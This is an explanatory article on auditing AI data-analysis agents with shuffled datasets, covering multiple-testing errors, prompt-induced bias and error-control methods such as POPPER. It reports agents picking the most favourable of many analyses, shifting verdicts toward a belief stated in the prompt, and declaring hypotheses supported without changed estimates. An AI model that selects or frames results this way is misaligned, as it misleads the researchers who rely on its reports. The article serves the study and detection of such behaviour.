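In some runs, the agent misread its own statistics. In one shuffled version of the affairs data, 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7% of people with children. The p-value was 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for other variables, so chance alone would usually produce a difference at least this large. The agent still answered 80 and wrote that the data provided evidence of a relation. This resembles a contradicted rule, because the agent's calculations conflicted with its conclusion.

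In other cases, the agent tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. In a shuffled version of the chimpanzee data, the p-values were 0.012 for sex, 0.31 for age and 0.14 for help from another chimpanzee, while a second type of model found nothing. The agent answered 60, a "weak yes". With three variables, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.012 or lower is up to 3.6%, before counting the second model. In the data on children's social learning, the smallest p-value was about 0.006. That analysis compared seven sites with a reference site on two outcomes, making 14 comparisons, so a value this small would appear by chance up to 8% of the time.

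These correlations did exist in the shuffled tables, so they are equivalent to rules that fit by accident. A reader can catch the first kind of error from the report alone, but needs to know how many tests the agent ran to catch the second.

Asking the agent how sure it is did not help much. A second instance of the agent reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a higher answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the true share on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data, which Rewolinski and colleagues call nearly uninformative. The question may be part of the problem, because the answers on six of the 11 shuffled datasets had a standard deviation below 6 points. The reviewer often had to predict whether an answer of 22 would rank above or below others close to 25, which is difficult even for a reviewer who knows that the data contain no relation.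 Asking for the probability that a relation exists would test more directly whether the agent can tell that there is none, and the designer could score those probabilities with the usual calibration measures.

### No relation, or one too small to matter

A large table can contain a real relation that is too weak to be useful. A school deciding whether to hire more teachers, for example, needs to know whether smaller classes improve results enough to justify the cost. Rewolinski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a different control, in which the signal explained 1% of the variation. The football and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks, because the agent's average answer on the 1% tables was a "yes".

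That answer wasn't a mistake, because the prompt had told the agent to judge by significance. With a single explanatory variable, 1% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which typically reaches significance with about 400 rows. If the user cares only about relations above a certain size, the question should state that size.

### What shuffling every column destroys

Shuffling every column removes the relation being tested and all the others. A shuffled table about marriages could include a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years. An agent that noticed such rows might answer "no" because the table looks corrupted, without testing the relation. The designer can avoid this by shuffling less.

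| What the designer shuffles | What survives | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Every column separately | The values in each column | Misread significance and choosing the best of several tests |
| The outcome only | Relations among the other columns | The same errors, in a more realistic table |
| The explanatory variable only | Relations between the outcome and the other columns | Presenting the effect of another variable as the answer |
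| Values that belong to whole groups, moved between groups | Similarities within each group | Treating members of a group as independent evidence |

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used the last method in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. Their data combined surveys of about 152,000 people's attitudes to the welfare state with national immigration figures. They moved the immigration figures between the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year and left everything else in place.

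This matters because people in the same country and year resemble one another. Each combination contains about 1,420 people. If 5% of the variation in attitudes lies between combinations, a test that treats all respondents as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of

√(1 + 1,419 × 0.05) ≈ 8.5.

This faulty test finds a significant relation about 82% of the time when the designer moves the immigration figures between whole combinations, but only about 5% of the time when the designer shuffles every column, because that shuffle breaks up the groups. An agent that always made this mistake would therefore look sound on fully shuffled data but go wrong on real data.

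### Choosing which analysis to report

An agent can also mislead without making an error in any one analysis, by choosing which one to report. The two agents that reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D were told to do so, but Miao and colleagues found that stating a belief in the prompt can be enough to sway an agent. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, four questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Each prompt contained a short paragraph expressing one of two opposing beliefs and asked for a rigorous analysis. The agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

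The agents wrote 160 reports, 20 for each belief on each question. An AI reviewer using a different company's model passed 137 of them (86%) as free of major errors. In a sample of 40 reports, at least two of three human reviewers passed 31. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model but not the 99 alternatives.

On the immigration question, the effects reported by agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 between human research teams with opposing views. The two groups of agents hardly differed in the first round. The gap grew as they used earlier results to decide which statistical models to try next, and grew again when they chose the final one. For example, two agents got almost identical negative estimates from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated its estimate as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate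 to differences between countries and added more controls.

When the researchers moved the immigration figures between combinations, a gap of 0.008 remained (p = 1 × 10⁻⁶). Moving the figures had removed any real relation, so the agents' choices must have produced this gap. It is 40% of the original gap, which suggests that the real data gave selective agents more to choose from. In the real data, analyses based on the number of immigrants in a country mostly gave negative results, and those based on new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

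The hidden alternatives matter because some will fit by accident, as some rules do for random number series. If an agent ran 100 independent tests at the 5% level on a table with no relation, it would have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one significant result. Tests on the same table are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but readers can't calculate it from the final report.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied the instructions more widely, testing five versions of the prompt with four models and three datasets in 4,946 runs. The prompts ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging the agent to search for a favourable result. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor that read the full record of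 each run rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the three milder prompts and 53% to 57% under the two that told the agent to look for support. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference in that study. According to Miao and colleagues, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that explicit prompting could push agents to inflate their estimates, but that ordinary or one-sided wording shifted them only modestly. These results seem to conflict with the immigration study, where belief alone had an effect. The length of the search may explain the difference, since belief made almost no difference in that study's first round either.

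Instructions can also change the verdict without changing the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), agents tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. When Claude Code was told to select results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed essentially the same, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. A test should therefore record the estimate and the verdict separately. Rewolinski and colleagues similarly found that the conclusion was the least stable step of an analysis and the choice of explanatory variable was the most stable.

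In some of the early runs by Bertran and colleagues, agents recalled published findings about red cards instead of analysing the data. Shuffling the data can reveal this, because an agent that answered from memory would also say "yes" on the shuffled version. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 64 on the real football data and 23 on the shuffled version, so memory alone can't explain its answers.

### Comparing a report with its alternatives

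The low cost of agents also makes it possible to see how unusual a reported result is. Miao and colleagues had agents with opposing and neutral beliefs generate thousands of analyses of the immigration data, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. For a reported result t, they define the m-value as

m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result of t or lower, share with a result of t or higher).

A p-value is how often new data would give a result this extreme if there were no relation. The m-value is how often a different acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result this extreme. The middle 95% of the agents' analyses had z-scores (the estimate divided by its standard error) between −5.3 and +2.9, so the same data supported significant results in both directions. Of 897 results reported by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. If the teams had chosen at random from the agents'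 analyses, the figure would have been about 5%.

This comparison cost about $100. An unusual analysis can still be good. If most agents make the same mistake, an analysis that avoids it will have a low m-value. The m-value also depends on the models, prompts and beliefs used to generate the alternatives.

Another safeguard is to fix the analysis before anyone can see the result. This is difficult when a language model produces the data, for instance by classifying texts, because a researcher can keep adjusting the prompt until they get the result they want. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose publishing the full procedure in advance and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no effect to find. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written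 by AI, which should be none. The other was to judge which of two consecutive days of eating had fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. Among set-ups that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9% for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets did not produce it on the next.

The diet figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs of days. Coin flips would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so a false effect would disappear on the next attempt 69% of the time even if the procedure gave no protection. The review task doesn't have this problem, because its true value is zero.

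### Controlling errors across many tests

An agent that can keep testing a hypothesis in new ways will eventually find support for it. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system designed to keep the overall risk of a false positive below a chosen level α, however many tests it runs.

One agent derives a testable implication of the hypothesis, and another carries out the test and returns a p-value. POPPER then converts the p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 if there is no effect:

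e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

If there is no effect and p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average of e is the integral of κp^(κ−1) from 0 to 1, which is 1. POPPER keeps a running product of the e-values. When there is no effect, this product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which starts at 1 and has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. With α at 5%, POPPER can therefore stop and accept the hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 20.

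In a worked example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The figures match κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p). The first test has a p-value of 1.0, so its e-value is 0.5. The second has a p-value of 0.0088 and an e-value of 5.33, which brings the product to 2.67. The third yields no result, and the fourth has a p-value of 0.00047 and an e-value of 23.1. Huang and colleagues give the final product as 30.78. The three completed tests alone would give 61.5, twice as much, so the system apparently counted the failed test as a p-value of 1. Both figures are above 20. The protection makes it harder for a single test to reach 20 on its own, since it would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less.

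The guarantee depends on three conditions. If the main hypothesis is false, there must be no effect in any of the tests. The agents must choose each test without having seen its data, and the decision to stop may depend only on the results so far. The first condition is the hardest to ensure. The second ZAP70 test measured whether the activity of ZAP70 correlated with that of interleukin-2 genes in different tissues. Tissues with more immune cells could show more activity in both, even if neither gene regulated the other. The p-value would then be correct, but the e-value would count as evidence for the wrong claim. POPPER uses a language model to check whether each test is relevant, so the first condition depends on that model's judgement.

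The p-values must also be valid. If the agent runs several versions of a test and returns only the best, as GPT-5.2-Codex sometimes did on shuffled data, the average e-value can exceed 1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Huang and colleagues report that POPPER controlled its error rate in six fields and matched nine PhD-level biologists and statisticians in about a tenth of the time. Fa and Culjak point out that the system has so far analysed only existing databases, so it can't run a new experiment to separate regulation from correlation. It outputs either "validated" or "unvalidated". "Unvalidated" means only that the evidence did not reach the threshold, so it is closer to an abstention than to a null answer.

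Shuffled data can directly test such a system, including the assumptions behind its statistical guarantee. The designer gives the system 100 hypotheses, each with its own shuffled data, and counts how many it validates. If the true error rate were 5%, ten or more false validations would occur less than 3% of the time, so a count that high would be good evidence that the guarantee had failed in practice. The shuffle has to preserve any groups within the data.
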